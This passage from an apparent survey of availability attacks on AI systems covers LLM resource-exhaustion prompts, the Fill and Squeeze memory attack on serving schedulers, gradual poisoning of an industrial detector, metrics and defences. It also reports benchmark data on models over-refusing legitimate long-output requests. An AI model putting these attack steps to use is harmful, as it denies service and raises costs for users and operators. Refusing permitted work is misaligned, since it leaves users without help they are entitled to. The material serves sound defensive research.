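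Given two unseen prompts, the predictor identified the one with the longer reasoning 71% of the time. Liu and colleagues report that each prediction takes about 0.2 milliseconds. That figure probably covers only the small network, since a 32-billion-parameter model needs much longer to read a prompt.

The table shows the average number of tokens that some of the tested models generated, including their reasoning. The ReasoningBomb puzzles here could be up to 256 tokens long.

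| Prompts | DeepSeek-R1 | Claude 4.5 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 | Average of ten models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions | 791 | 401 | 1,232 | 781 | 1,158 |
| Competition mathematics | 18,136 | 9,591 | 2,222 | 11,534 | 11,926 |
| Decoy problems | 1,067 | 10,754 | 11,301 | 5,415 | 7,928 |
| Puzzles from an ordinary language model | 15,721 | 20,465 | 6,400 | 15,949 | 13,904 |
| ReasoningBomb | 21,538 | 24,701 | 6,783 | 21,646 | 18,759 |

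ReasoningBomb's prompts made models generate 16 times as many tokens as short factual questions did, but only 1.6 times as many as competition mathematics problems did. Puzzles written by a language model with no special training had about three quarters of the effect, and almost the same effect on GPT-5. Most of the extra work therefore comes from the difficulty of the questions, and many legitimate users also ask hard questions.

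The choice of comparison matters just as much for the effect on a whole service. In a simulation by Liu and colleagues, attackers who sent 10% of the requests used 64.3% of the computing time. Simple arithmetic gives the same figure if everyone else asks short factual questions:

(0.1 × 18,759) / (0.1 × 18,759 + 0.9 × 1,158) ≈ 64.3%

If everyone else were solving competition mathematics problems instead, the attackers' share would be about 15%.

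### How a server shares its processors and memory

A server handles each request in two stages. In the first, called prefill, the model reads the whole prompt in one pass. In the second, called decoding, it writes one token per pass. The intermediate results that the server keeps for each token of the prompt and response are called keys and values, and they make up the key-value cache, or KV cache. The memory it needs for each token is

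2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

where the 2 covers keys and values. A model with 32 layers, 8 key-value heads, 128 numbers per head and 2 bytes per number needs about 131 kilobytes per token, so a 32,000-token response takes up 4.2 gigabytes. A processor with 48 gigabytes of memory might have 27 left for the cache after loading an 8-billion-parameter model and keeping some in reserve. That is enough for only six such responses at once.

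Servers process requests in batches because each pass through the model can then serve many users. With older methods, a batch stayed together until its longest response was complete, so one long response delayed everyone else in the batch. Modern systems, such as the open-source vLLM and SGLang, use continuous batching, in which the server can replace a finished request with a waiting one immediately.

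The server's scheduler decides which requests to admit. By default, vLLM admits them in order of arrival. If the first request in the queue needs more memory than is free, every request behind it waits too, even those that would fit. Engineers call this head-of-line blocking.

A request needs more memory with every token it produces. When memory runs out, vLLM pauses the most recently admitted request and frees its memory, a step called preemption. To resume the request, the server must copy the stored results back from slower memory or recompute them.

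### Why a long response may delay nobody else

Continuous batching explains why a long-output attack hardly delayed other users' first token in the experiment mentioned earlier. In *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, Tianyi Wang and colleagues calculate that one malicious request delays another user's first token on average by at most

*T*/*B*

where *T* is the time the model needs to read the attacker's prompt and *B* is the number of requests in a batch. If *T* is 100 milliseconds and *B* is 16, the delay is about 6 milliseconds. The length of the attacker's response does not appear in the formula, because that response keeps one place in the batch while other requests pass through the remaining 15.

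Other users still waited about 7% longer for each token after the first, because the processor has to read the stored results of every active request each time it produces a token.

The formula assumes that the server has spare capacity and enough memory. Long responses use up memory, so a successful attack can make this assumption false, and the formula then underestimates the harm.

### Attacking the scheduler

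Tianyi Wang and colleagues designed an attack called Fill and Squeeze to exhaust a server's memory. The attacker first sends requests that produce long responses until memory is almost full, then sends shorter requests to push memory use just over the limit, so that the server keeps pausing and resuming other users' requests. The attacker can't see how much memory is in use, but can estimate it from the time between tokens in their own responses. If memory is already overfull, the attacker waits, because the server might otherwise pause the attacker's own requests.

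Each of the shorter requests can cause much more work than it takes to process. If the server pauses a user's request that has reached 8,000 tokens, it may have to recompute the results for all 8,000 tokens, although the attacker's request added only about 500.

The table shows the average time in seconds that legitimate users waited for their first token on vLLM, running on one graphics processor. LoopLLM makes a model repeat itself, and ExtendAttack encodes parts of a question so that the model has to decode them.

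| Attack | Qwen3-8B | Gemma3-12B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Engorgio | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| LoopLLM | 1.80 | 3.46 | 1.07 |
| ExtendAttack | 0.85 | 10.55 | 13.29 |
| Fill and Squeeze with plain requests | 11.05 | 97.83 | 5.31 |
| Fill and Squeeze with ExtendAttack | 35.95 | 104.50 | 16.08 |

The table does not support the broad claim by Tianyi Wang and colleagues that attacks on the model are largely ineffective against modern servers. ExtendAttack made users of Gemma3-12B wait about 80 times longer than normal. On the DeepSeek model, it caused longer delays on its own than Fill and Squeeze did with plain requests.

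The results on SGLang are even harder to reconcile with the claim. On Gemma3-12B, LoopLLM delayed the first token by an average of 267 seconds, longer than the 212 seconds under Fill and Squeeze, and even Engorgio delayed it by 201 seconds. SGLang reserves space in advance for up to 4,096 future tokens per request, so its queue can become blocked before the memory is full. Attacks on the model seem harmless unless they happen to exhaust the server's memory, in which case they are serious. Fill and Squeeze exhausts it more reliably and often at lower cost.

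The averages also don't show how unevenly the delay is spread among users. On Qwen3-8B, the average wait was 11 seconds, but the slowest 1% of requests took at least 400 seconds. If 2.5% of users waited 400 seconds and everyone else waited the normal time, the average would be about 10 seconds.

Both parts of the attack are necessary. In a separate set of tests on Qwen3-8B, the full attack caused an average wait of 12.1 seconds, compared with 3.6 seconds for filling memory without the second stage. The shorter requests alone had no effect.

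More memory makes the attack harder. Spreading the model across four processors instead of two greatly reduced the delays, and with eight processors an attack of the same strength failed. The attack also failed on Llama 3.1, where the prompt and response were limited to 8,192 tokens combined and the model tended to finish early.

The researchers worked with an industry partner to test only whether timing reveals memory use in a real deployment of a 235-billion-parameter model. They did not attack a commercial service. Their method identified the correct range of memory use, out of ten, 77% of the time on one server, compared with 87% in the laboratory. Accuracy fell to 68% when the service split requests between two servers and the researchers did not recalibrate the method.

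### Servers that failed at ten requests a minute

ThinkTrap's results seem to contradict the idea that long responses do little harm. Li and colleagues report that ten requests a minute, a common limit for one account, can cut a service's throughput to 1% of normal or make it fail completely. They measured this only on their own servers. On commercial services, they measured response length and avoided causing disruption.

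One server ran an 8-billion-parameter model on four consumer graphics cards (RTX 2080 Ti). Each attack prompt kept it busy for about four minutes, so at ten requests a minute, about 40 could be running at once. After about 80 prompts, the server ran out of memory and many requests failed.

This server was unusually weak. It slowed down markedly even when the researchers limited responses to 256 tokens, and ten such responses a minute amount to only 43 tokens a second. Ten ordinary users asking for a paragraph each would presumably have overloaded it too. It also used the Transformers library, which is not designed mainly for serving many users.

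Li and colleagues also tested a 70-billion-parameter model on a more realistic server, with eight Ascend 910B processors and 64 gigabytes of memory on each. It collapsed after several tens of attack prompts, even with a filter for repetitive output. The server handled requests in order of arrival, so this fits Tianyi Wang and colleagues' account of how a queue gets blocked when memory is full. The introduction to *ThinkTrap* mentions similar damage from only five requests a minute on 16 Ascend processors, but the results sections do not describe this test.

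A single account may therefore be able to disable a single server, but the experiments don't show that it could disable a large commercial service. A provider with thousands of processors can spread the requests across them, so an attacker would need many accounts to fill the memory of a significant share.

### Limits on length, requests and memory

Limiting response length is the most direct defence. If a server has room for 200,000 tokens and allows 32,000 per response, six responses can almost fill it. With a limit of 4,000, an attacker needs 50 responses. But reasoning models often need thousands of tokens for legitimate problems, so a low limit would make them fail on the questions people use them for. On the weak ThinkTrap server, a limit of 1,024 tokens made almost no difference, and only a limit of 128 kept performance stable.

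As with sponge examples, limiting the number of requests is not enough, because ThinkTrap can stay within the limit. A token budget for each account tracks the server's work more closely, but an attacker can spread requests across several accounts. Tianyi Wang and colleagues therefore suggest a memory quota for each person or organisation, low enough that none can fill the cache alone. To enforce this, the operator needs a reliable way to link accounts, such as payment details.

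Schedulers can also stop long requests from holding up short ones. Li and colleagues tested a method that sends a request to the back of the queue after a fixed number of tokens, such as 1,024. Suppose a server handles one request at a time, and ten users who each need 500 tokens are waiting behind an attacker who needs 32,000. With this method, the last user's response is complete after the server has produced about 6,000 tokens, instead of 37,000.

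This defence worked against a single attacker in tests, but it slowed down legitimate requests for long responses, and several attackers could still crowd the queue. Letting small requests go ahead of a large one that does not fit in memory removes most head-of-line blocking. However, an attacker could then take the free places with small requests, and a legitimate large request might wait for a long time.

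When the server has to pause a request, it can also pause the one using the most memory instead of the newest. This is more likely to pause the attacker's request, but it also interrupts people with long documents more often. Sending tokens in groups would hide their exact timing, which would make Fill and Squeeze less efficient because the attacker could no longer estimate memory use accurately.

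### Recognising an attack

Filters work well against prompts that look strange. In Liu and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-32B, an input filter caught every Engorgio prompt and every prompt from AutoDoS, an attack that uses inputs of about 5,000 tokens. It caught 10% of decoy problems and only 0.2% of ReasoningBomb prompts. When the filter also examined the output, it flagged 1.6% of ReasoningBomb attempts and 1.1% of genuine competition mathematics problems, so it could barely distinguish the attack from legitimate use.

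Li and colleagues tried to detect repetition by looking for four-token sequences that recurred too often. This gave little protection against ThinkTrap, because the model kept repeating the same ideas in different words. The detector also slowed the server before the attack had much effect, because it had to inspect every response.

An attacker may not need a specially designed prompt. Tianyi Wang and colleagues found that plain requests for long, structured text produced about as many tokens as optimised prompts, and cost 100 to 500 times less to prepare. These requests look ordinary, so a filter that examines them one at a time won't find anything suspicious. An operator can instead monitor each account over time and slow down those that almost always produce responses of the maximum length, but this might also slow down legitimate users, such as a researcher who uses the service only for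 difficult proofs.

Providers also gain little by storing the results of earlier prompts. Liu and colleagues reward variety in their puzzles partly to prevent a provider from reusing stored prefill results, but reusing them would save almost no computation, because reading a 60-token prompt takes very little compared with writing 17,000 tokens. To save more, the provider would have to reuse whole responses, which works only if the attacker repeats a prompt and the service can give everyone the same answer.

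### When the damage is the bill

In a denial-of-wallet attack, which resembles the cost harvesting described earlier, the damage is the cost of the extra computation.

Suppose a company offers a free chatbot and pays a model provider 10 dollars per million output tokens, the price that Li and colleagues list for Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025. An attacker sends ten requests a minute for a day, or 14,400 requests. The company pays about 167 dollars if each request produces 1,158 tokens, as with a short factual question, and about 2,700 dollars if each produces 18,759, the average for a ReasoningBomb prompt.

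Who loses money depends on how the service charges. Under a fixed monthly subscription, the provider pays for the extra tokens, which is the case that concerns Liu and colleagues. If a retrieved document contains a decoy, the company or user whose request retrieved it pays. An attacker who buys access by the token pays for their own long responses, so the provider loses money only if it charges less than the tokens cost to generate. Those responses could still fill a server's memory and delay other customers.

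A spending limit caps the bill, but it can turn denial of wallet into denial of service. If the company in the example stops the chatbot after 500 dollars, the attack reaches the limit in under five hours and nobody can use the chatbot for the rest of the day. A separate limit for each user avoids this, as long as the attacker can't easily create new accounts.

### Recorded attacks on hosted models

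The companies hit by the best-known attacks on commercial chatbots have not reported that crafted prompts were involved. OpenAI attributed ChatGPT outages in November 2023 to an abnormal traffic pattern that looked like a distributed denial-of-service attack, in which many machines flood a service with requests. In January 2025, DeepSeek temporarily restricted new registrations, citing large-scale malicious attacks on its services. It also faced a surge in genuine demand because its app had just become extremely popular.

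In 2024, the security company Sysdig described attackers who used stolen cloud credentials to run language models, and estimated that this could cost a victim more than 46,000 dollars a day. The thieves want the computation for themselves or for resale, so the bill is a side effect. Because they can use normal prompts, limits on response length would do little to stop them. The account owner needs to protect the credentials, set a spending limit and watch for unusual use.

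An operator's records should help separate these cases. A traffic flood sharply increases the number of requests, while a stolen account shows a sudden rise in use by one customer, often from an unfamiliar location. With crafted prompts, the number of requests may stay normal while tokens per request rise. An operator that records only the number of requests could mistake such an attack for a hardware problem or for users asking harder questions.

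## How the loss of availability is measured

Request counts and other measures can look normal while users lose service. The main measures cover wrong answers, refusals, slow or resource-intensive computation, and financial cost.

### Wrong answers and refused requests

The usual measure for indiscriminate poisoning is the fall in accuracy on clean test data:

accuracy loss = accuracy without poison − accuracy at poisoning rate *p*

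An attack's effect can look small when reported as lost accuracy and large when reported as added error. TGDA, the strongest of the attacks on neural networks described earlier, lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by only 5.5 percentage points but more than doubled its error. The poisoning rate also depends on the denominator. If a training set contains equal amounts of clean and poisoned data, the rate is 50% when divided by the total and 100% when divided by the clean data alone. For the gibberish backdoor in language models, the number of poisoned documents mattered more than their share, so a percentage alone would mislead.

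For a filter, the main measure is

false positive rate = legitimate inputs rejected / all legitimate inputs

The measured rejection rate depends on what counts as rejection. When Nelson and colleagues attacked SpamBayes with a list of Usenet words, the rate was 24%, or 53% if mail marked "unsure" is counted as rejected.

The equivalent for a chatbot is

refusal rate = legitimate requests refused / all legitimate requests

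Studies of jamming often count only the questions that the system answered before the attack. Suppose a chatbot answers 80 of 100 questions and refuses the rest, and an attack then blocks 60 of the 80. The attack's success rate by this measure is 75%, while the refusal rate rises by 60 percentage points, from 20% to 80%. Studies that use different measures may therefore report different figures for identical results.

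Models also refuse some requests when nobody is attacking. In *BenchOverflow*, Feiglin, Hutnik and Lapid (2026) found that nine models refused 1% to 5% of everyday requests, as judged by another language model.

A refusal rate also does not capture answers that have become less useful. Feiglin and colleagues tested a reminder to be concise as a simple defence against overlong answers. With the reminder, the share of everyday requests that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered fully fell from 93.2% to 54.8%. Most of the affected answers became partial, so the share it failed to answer at all rose only from 0.2% to 1.3%, and a count of refusals would have barely changed.

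### Computation, delay and completed requests

The table defines the main measures of resources and speed.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Energy ratio | energy used on an attack input / energy used on a normal input |
| Output length | reasoning tokens + answer tokens |
| Latency | time when the answer ends − time when the user sends the request |
| Time to first token | time when the first token arrives − time when the user sends the request |
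| Time per output token | (latency − time to first token) / (output tokens − 1) |
| Throughput | requests completed / length of the test |
| Goodput | legitimate requests completed within their time limit / length of the test |

An attack can affect one kind of delay and not another. In tests of Fill and Squeeze by Tianyi Wang and colleagues, the older Engorgio attack did not increase the time to first token on Qwen3-8B, but it raised the time per output token from 34.8 to 48.2 milliseconds. A full 500-token answer would have taken about 24 seconds instead of 17.5.

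An operator who measures throughput in tokens instead of requests can miss an attack completely. Suppose a server produces 1,000 tokens a second and ordinary answers contain 200 tokens, so it completes five requests a second. If an attacker takes half of the capacity, the server still produces 1,000 tokens a second but completes only 2.5 legitimate requests a second. If 40% of those finish too late to be useful, goodput is 1.5 requests a second, down from as many as five.

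Server-side measures can be misleading too. On Gemma3-12B, the LoopLLM attack made the server pause requests 3,414 times, and legitimate users waited 3.5 seconds on average for their first token. Fill and Squeeze with plain requests caused 1,367 pauses, but the average wait was 98 seconds.

### How a few long requests delay everyone

Long requests can delay other users by far more than their share of the work suggests. Queueing theory has a standard formula for the average wait at a server that handles one request at a time, in order of arrival, when requests arrive at random:

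*W* = *λE*[*S*²] / (2(1 − *ρ*)), where *ρ* = *λE*[*S*]

Here *λ* is the number of requests per second, *S* is the time a request takes to process, and *E* means the average. *ρ* is the share of time the server is busy.

Suppose the server receives 0.5 requests a second and each takes 1 second. It is busy half of the time, so the average wait is 0.5 × 1 / (2 × 0.5), or 0.5 seconds. An attacker then makes 1% of the requests take 50 seconds:

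1. The average processing time becomes 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 50 = 1.49 seconds, so *ρ* is 0.745.
2. The average of the squared times becomes 0.99 × 1² + 0.01 × 50² = 25.99.
3. The average wait becomes 0.5 × 25.99 / (2 × 0.255), or about 25.5 seconds.

The server has 49% more work, but the average wait is 51 times as long. Most of the increase comes from the squared term, which weights the few long requests heavily. If the same extra work arrived as ordinary one-second requests, the average wait would be only about 1.5 seconds. Stopping every request after 10 seconds would reduce the wait under attack to about 1.1 seconds. Without a limit, if slightly more than 2% of the requests took 50 seconds, work would arrive faster than the server could do it and the queue would keep growing.

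When a server processes requests in batches and has enough memory, waits are usually much shorter than the formula predicts. Once memory is full, waits can be longer than predicted, because the formula leaves out the work that the server repeats after pausing requests.

Liu and colleagues estimated the effect of their ReasoningBomb prompts by simulating a service in which a server handles one request at a time, using all eight of its processors. When attack prompts replaced 10% of the requests, the number of legitimate requests completed per minute fell by 28.5% with a response limit of about 4,000 tokens, and by 49.8% with a limit of about 32,000. A batching server with free memory would probably lose less. Part of the fall comes from the design of the test, because replacing a tenth of the legitimate requests would reduce their throughput by 10% even if the attack prompts took no longer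 than ordinary ones.

The results are also hard to reconcile with each other. At the higher limit, attackers used 64.3% of the computing time. If the server was always busy and legitimate requests took as long as before, legitimate throughput should also have fallen by 64.3%. It fell by only 49.8%, so the legitimate requests in the attacked run were probably shorter on average. The two figures agree much better at the lower limit, where attackers used 27.4% of the time.

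### The victim's cost and the attacker's cost

An attack that costs the victim a lot may still be unattractive if it costs the attacker even more. If the attacker sends *N* requests, the ratio of the two costs is

cost ratio = *Nv* / (*F* + *Na*)

where *v* is the victim's cost per request, *a* is the attacker's cost per request, and *F* is the cost of finding the attack.

Li and colleagues are unusual in reporting *F* for their ThinkTrap attack. The highest figure they report is 44 cents, for an OpenAI model. Suppose an attacker spends the 10 cents needed for Gemini 2.5 Pro and then uses the prompt on a free chatbot that runs on that model. If every response reaches 4,096 tokens, each costs the chatbot's owner about 4 cents. The cost ratio is then only 0.41 after one request but 41 after 100. A published ratio is therefore of little use unless the number of requests is also given.

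Liu and colleagues' amplification figure leaves out *F*, which here is the computation needed to train the model that writes the prompts. Their average amplification also depends on how they calculate it. For their shortest prompts, it is 287 across all samples, but 302 if they calculate a ratio for each of the ten target models and then average those ratios.

The costs in Tianyi Wang and colleagues' tests are also incomplete, because they cover only the tokens sent and received. The strongest version of Fill and Squeeze cost 42 cents on Qwen3-8B, compared with $1.18 for Engorgio. The attacker also has to use a server that matches the victim's to train a program that estimates memory use.

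Token counts are a poor measure of financial cost when models differ in price. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists the price of a million output tokens as 0.20 dollars on Gemini 2.0 Flash and 180 dollars on GPT-5.4-pro. ReasoningBomb's average response of 18,759 tokens would cost a customer less than half a cent on Gemini 2.0 Flash and 3.38 dollars on GPT-5.4-pro.

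### Why published figures are hard to compare

The choice of baseline can greatly change how strong an attack appears. Liu and colleagues report in their abstract that ReasoningBomb produced 6 to 7 times as many tokens as "benign queries". That figure matches a baseline that averages short factual questions and SimpleBench, another set of questions, but leaves out competition mathematics. Compared with the mathematics problems, ReasoningBomb produced only 1.6 times as many tokens.

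Manu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service*, included a more revealing baseline, prompts of three to seven random words. They compared these with short prompts found by a search with a genetic algorithm. Their measure is

over-generation factor = output tokens / context window

where the context window is the amount of text that a model is designed to handle at once. On the small model Phi-3, the search reached an average factor of 1.39, compared with 0.51 for random words. On DeepSeek-Coder, it reached 0.49 and random words reached 0.50. Manu and colleagues' claim that the search beats every baseline across the models is therefore wrong for DeepSeek-Coder. If they had compared it only with ordinary instructions, which averaged 0.24, the search would have seemed to double the length of the output.

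They also allowed each model to write up to four times its context window. A second method, which trains a small network to write the prompts, made Phi-3 produce at least twice its context window in 64.3% of runs. A service that ended every answer at the context window would record no such cases. The factor also depends on the size of the window. Phi-3's average output of about 11,000 tokens gives a factor of 2.7, but the same output from a model with a million-token window would give about 0.01, even though producing it might take far more computation.

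A low limit on response length has the opposite effect, because it hides how long the responses would have become. Li and colleagues stopped responses from commercial models at 4,096 tokens, so a response that reached the limit shows only that the model would have written at least that much. In the main test on their own server, they allowed 32,768 tokens. The damage to that server and the response lengths from commercial models therefore can't be combined to predict the effect on a commercial service.

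Averages hide differences between users. In Manu and colleagues' tests on DeepSeek-Coder, half of the responses to the optimised prompts took less than 14 seconds and the average was 59 seconds, but 5% took more than 419 seconds. Random words produced almost the same average, 57 seconds, but the slowest 5% of responses took more than 304 seconds. The optimised prompts caused clearly longer delays in the slowest cases, although on average they produced no more output than random words and took only slightly longer.

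Percentiles can also hide the worst cases. In Tianyi Wang and colleagues' tests of the LoopLLM attack on a small DeepSeek model, the average time to first token was 1.07 seconds, but the 99th percentile was only 0.56 seconds. For both figures to be right, the slowest 1% of users must have waited more than 50 seconds on average.

Many experiments measure the delay only for the attacker, not for other users. Manu and colleagues timed each response on its own, and the 6,000-fold slowdown on Azure also covers only the researchers' own requests. On a shared server with plenty of memory, other users might hardly notice such an attack.

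Energy figures need a similar check because some come from simulations. For example, the 57% increase from sponge poisoning comes from a simulated chip that skips multiplications by zero. The same model might therefore use hardly any extra energy on an ordinary graphics processor.

### Benchmarks and proposed standards

Zhang and colleagues surveyed attacks that make language models use excessive resources and found that researchers use different measures, datasets and test conditions, which makes comparison difficult. They propose measuring each attack at three levels:

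1. For the model, record output length and latency.
2. For the hardware, record how heavily the attack uses the graphics processor and its memory.
3. For the service, record throughput.

They recommend using at least one measure from each level whenever possible, which would expose an attack that produces long answers but barely affects the service. However, high processor use is also normal on a busy, well-run server, so it is informative only when compared with processor use under ordinary traffic. The proposal omits goodput, percentiles and the attacker's costs. It also covers only resources, so it would not detect a poisoned classifier that answers quickly and wrongly.

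Feiglin and colleagues' BenchOverflow is closer to a finished benchmark. It contains nine kinds of plain-language request that tend to produce long answers, such as demands for a very large number of items or for the full text of a book. The researchers sent 100 requests of each kind to nine models, four times each, and limited every answer to 5,000 tokens. They report the cap-saturation rate, which is the share of answers that reach 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 tokens, and compare it with the rate for everyday requests. Demands for extreme length and requests that split into unusually many tokens reached the limit most often.

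The repeated runs are useful because some models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, sometimes gave answers to the same request that differed in length by more than 1,000 tokens. But models count tokens differently, so 5,000 tokens can be a different amount of text for each one. BenchOverflow also does not test a shared server, so its results don't measure how much availability other users would lose.

Manu and colleagues' benchmark instead compares attack methods. It tests the genetic algorithm on three models and the prompt-writing network on four, but only two models appear in both tests. All the models are old and small, with at most 13 billion parameters.

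Measuring the loss of service caused by a long answer requires a particular server, a realistic mix of legitimate requests and a time limit, and the result may change if the operator adds memory or changes the scheduler. Benchmarks for jailbreaks and prompt injection can score each answer separately, without simulating other users. A jailbreak benchmark can send a model a fixed list of forbidden requests and count how many it carries out, and a prompt injection benchmark can count how often the model follows a planted instruction.

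Deciding what counts as a failure is also harder. A model that carries out a forbidden request has done something its developer wanted to prevent, but a very long answer may be exactly what a legitimate user asked for. In BenchOverflow, Qwen3-4B refused 82% of demands for extreme length and GPT-5 refused 10%. A benchmark that rewarded only short answers would favour refusals, even though refusals make the model less available to someone who needs a long document. A refusal does not guarantee a short answer either, since Feiglin and colleagues found that several models, including GPT-5, sometimes declined a request and then kept writing almost to the limit.

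## How the three kinds of attack differ in practice, and where they overlap

A defender who discovers an attack needs to know who was harmed, how the attacker got in, and what can still be repaired. The answers differ for availability, integrity and confidentiality attacks, although many real cases combine more than one kind. The table shows the typical forms of each.

| | Availability attack | Integrity attack | Confidentiality attack |
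|---|---|---|---|
| Who suffers | Users who lose service, and whoever pays for the extra computation | People who rely on the wrong result | People in the training data, users, or the model's owner |
| Minimum access | Queries, a document the model will retrieve, or some training data | Control of one input, or of some training data | Queries, or a view of network traffic |
| Need to stay hidden | The loss can be obvious, but the cause often can't | Until the attacker has used the wrong result | While the attacker is collecting information |
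| When the damage shows | From seconds to months later | Often only after someone has acted on the result | Possibly never |
| What the defender can undo | Service can return, but lost time can't | The model can be repaired, but past decisions need separate correction | Very little, because the attacker keeps a copy |

### Victims, access and concealment

The user of a system under attack may be the attacker or the victim. Vassilev and colleagues point out that indirect prompt injection often harms the system's main user. Banning that user would punish the victim and leave the document that contains the injected instructions in place.

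An operator can't infer much about an attacker's goal from the attacker's level of access. Being able to query the model is enough for energy-latency attacks, some attacks that cause wrong predictions, and many that extract information. If one account sends 100,000 strange queries, its owner may be searching for slow inputs, looking for mistakes to exploit, or copying the model. To tell which, the operator has to look at what the queries have in common.

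Availability and integrity attackers differ more clearly in how much they need concealment. Barreno and colleagues observe that users who notice a failure may abandon the system, while a failure that nobody notices can be even more dangerous. Abandonment is a success for an attacker who wants to deny service, but it usually means an integrity attack has failed, because nobody relies on the system's results any more.

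According to Vassilev and colleagues, an attacker sent VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, samples that were similar but not identical to a family of ransomware. This caused the service to misclassify that family. The attack depended on concealment, because the attacker benefits only as long as people trust the classification.

Some availability attackers also need to hide. If a restaurant owner plants a document that stops a chatbot from answering questions about the restaurant's bad reviews, the attack works only until the chatbot's operator finds the document and deletes it. An attacker who wants to run up a company's bill also has to avoid detection, so that the company keeps paying.

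### Do ordinary performance metrics reveal the attack?

Vassilev and colleagues say that availability poisoning makes a classifier much worse, so standard performance metrics usually reveal it. These include accuracy, precision (the share of flagged items that should have been flagged) and recall (the share of items that should be flagged that the classifier catches). Vassilev and colleagues add that preventing the attack during training may be better than discovering it during testing or deployment.

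The rule works for sudden, widespread damage, provided the operator checks the right metric. The Usenet attack on SpamBayes raised the filter's recall but cut its precision from 100% to about 80% with equal numbers of spam and legitimate messages.

Slow degradation can escape a check that compares each model only with the previous version. Suppose an operator retrains a model every week and rejects any new version that is more than one percentage point less accurate than the last. An attacker who lowers accuracy by half a point each week never triggers the check, but the model loses 10 points in 20 weeks. Comparing every version with the original on a fixed, trusted test set would reveal the problem in the third week, when the total loss exceeds one point.

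A fixed test set becomes outdated. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020) cites a case in which an industrial process changed so much between two rounds of data collection that a detector trained on the older data became useless. A falling score on old data may therefore reflect a real change in the process. The operator needs recent data from a source the attacker can't influence, which may be hard to find in a system that learns from its own sensors or users.

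Metrics that don't measure computation won't show rising bills. Sponge poisoning, for example, corrupts training to raise energy use while leaving accuracy almost unchanged. An attacker can also raise usage gradually. An increase of 10% a week more than triples the bill in 12 weeks, although each week looks much like the one before. Tracking the cost of each completed request would help, but that cost also rises when legitimate customers start asking harder questions.

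### Repairing the damage

An operator can often end an overload by blocking the requests that cause it, but repairing a poisoned model takes more preparation. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), a catalogue for developers and auditors, recommends backing up both the training data and the model. It adds that systems that keep learning in use should allow a return to the last version at any time.

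However, the last saved version may already be poisoned. If an attack began 12 weeks before anyone noticed it and the operator keeps backups for eight weeks, every saved model dates from after the attack began and may be compromised. Slow poisoning is therefore harder to reverse as well as to notice.

After an integrity attack, someone has to find the decisions it affected, such as letting malware through or approving a loan that a bank should have refused, because restoring a clean model does not reverse them. Vassilev and colleagues describe a technique called poison forensics, which traces an attack detected after deployment back to the malicious training examples. This helps the operator clean the data, but someone still has to tell the people who relied on the earlier results.

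Of the three kinds of attack, confidentiality attacks do the damage that is hardest to undo. A developer can use machine unlearning to remove a person's record from a model, either by retraining without it or by adjusting the parameters to approximate the same result. Neither method affects information that an attacker has already copied.

### Cases that the definitions classify differently

The most awkward case in NIST's taxonomy is a poisoned detector in a factory or water plant. Kravchik and colleagues studied detectors that learn the normal pattern of a plant's sensor readings. The detector predicts the readings and raises an alarm if the largest gap between a reading and its prediction stays above a threshold for a set period. The plant regularly retrains the detector on new readings that did not trigger an alarm.

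The attacker controls one or more sensors and wants to report, for example, that a full water tank is nearly empty, so that the tank overflows. An untouched detector would notice such a strange reading. The attacker therefore prepares it in advance:

1. Send slightly false readings that stay below the alarm threshold.
2. Let the plant retrain the detector on them.
3. Test whether the planned attack would now pass, and whether normal readings still raise no alarm.
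4. If not, calculate the next change that would bring the detector closer to accepting the attack.
5. If that change would itself raise an alarm, go back to the last one that did not and take smaller steps.

Let *D*ₚ be the false readings, *w*\* the parameters of the retrained detector, *L* its prediction error and *g* its alarm score. The attacker's problem is

choose *D*ₚ to minimise *L*(planned attack, *w*\*), while keeping *g*(*D*ₚ, *w*\*) ≤ *τ* and *g*(normal readings, *w*\*) ≤ *τ*

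The last condition stops the attacker from shifting what the detector classifies as normal, because genuine readings would then set off alarms. Kravchik and colleagues demonstrated the method on synthetic data and on data from a real industrial system. They assumed the attacker has full knowledge of the detector, and they consider this realistic because state-sponsored groups often attack such systems.

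Vassilev and colleagues list this attack under availability poisoning. Under the 2010 taxonomy it is an integrity attack, because the detector misses something hostile. It also fits better as an integrity attack under Vassilev and colleagues' own rule for poisoning, because the attacker deliberately keeps the detector working normally on everything else. The availability label makes more sense for the plant, which may have to shut down after the tank overflows.

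The attack on Microsoft's chatbot Tay is also hard to classify. In 2016, users taught Tay to produce offensive messages through its conversations on Twitter, and Microsoft took it offline within a day. Poretschkin and colleagues consider such a chatbot partly unavailable even while it answers promptly, because it no longer provides its function "in its original form and quality". NIST's index lists "misaligned outputs" under integrity. Under the 2016 definition by Papernot and colleagues, the attack was on integrity if the users wanted those particular messages, but on availability if they wanted only to make Tay useless.

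The trigger that makes a language model write gibberish is an integrity attack under NIST's poisoning rule, which is based on how many inputs are affected, but an availability attack under NIST's general definition for generative AI, which is based on what users lose. The availability label fits the victim's experience better, but the integrity label is more useful for testing, since a defender who expects widespread errors may never try the trigger.

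Unlearnable data fits both the accuracy-based definition of an availability attack and NIST's 2004 wording, which covers the use of information as well as access to it. However, availability normally means availability to people who are entitled to use something. If a company copied unlearnable pictures without permission, their publisher has denied it a benefit it may have had no right to. Supplying the same pictures to a hospital that had paid for a usable dataset would be an attack.

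A correct answer that arrives too late counts as an availability failure under the 2016 definition and NIST's 2025 definition, but not under the 2010 formula or the 2011 definition. Neither of the newer definitions sets a maximum delay. Poretschkin and colleagues ask operators to set one for each application. A delay of 100 milliseconds hardly matters in a chatbot, but a car travelling at 30 metres a second covers three metres in that time. If the car's software treats the outdated position as current, the delay has also produced a wrong result.

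The definitions disagree about how to classify an attack that makes a model refuse one chosen topic, as they do about one that trains a filter to block one message. If the attacker used training data, the attack falls under availability in the 2010 taxonomy but under integrity in NIST's poisoning rule. If the attacker used a planted document instead, the attack could fit either category, because Vassilev and colleagues list blocking certain capabilities under availability but suppressing or hiding certain sources under integrity.

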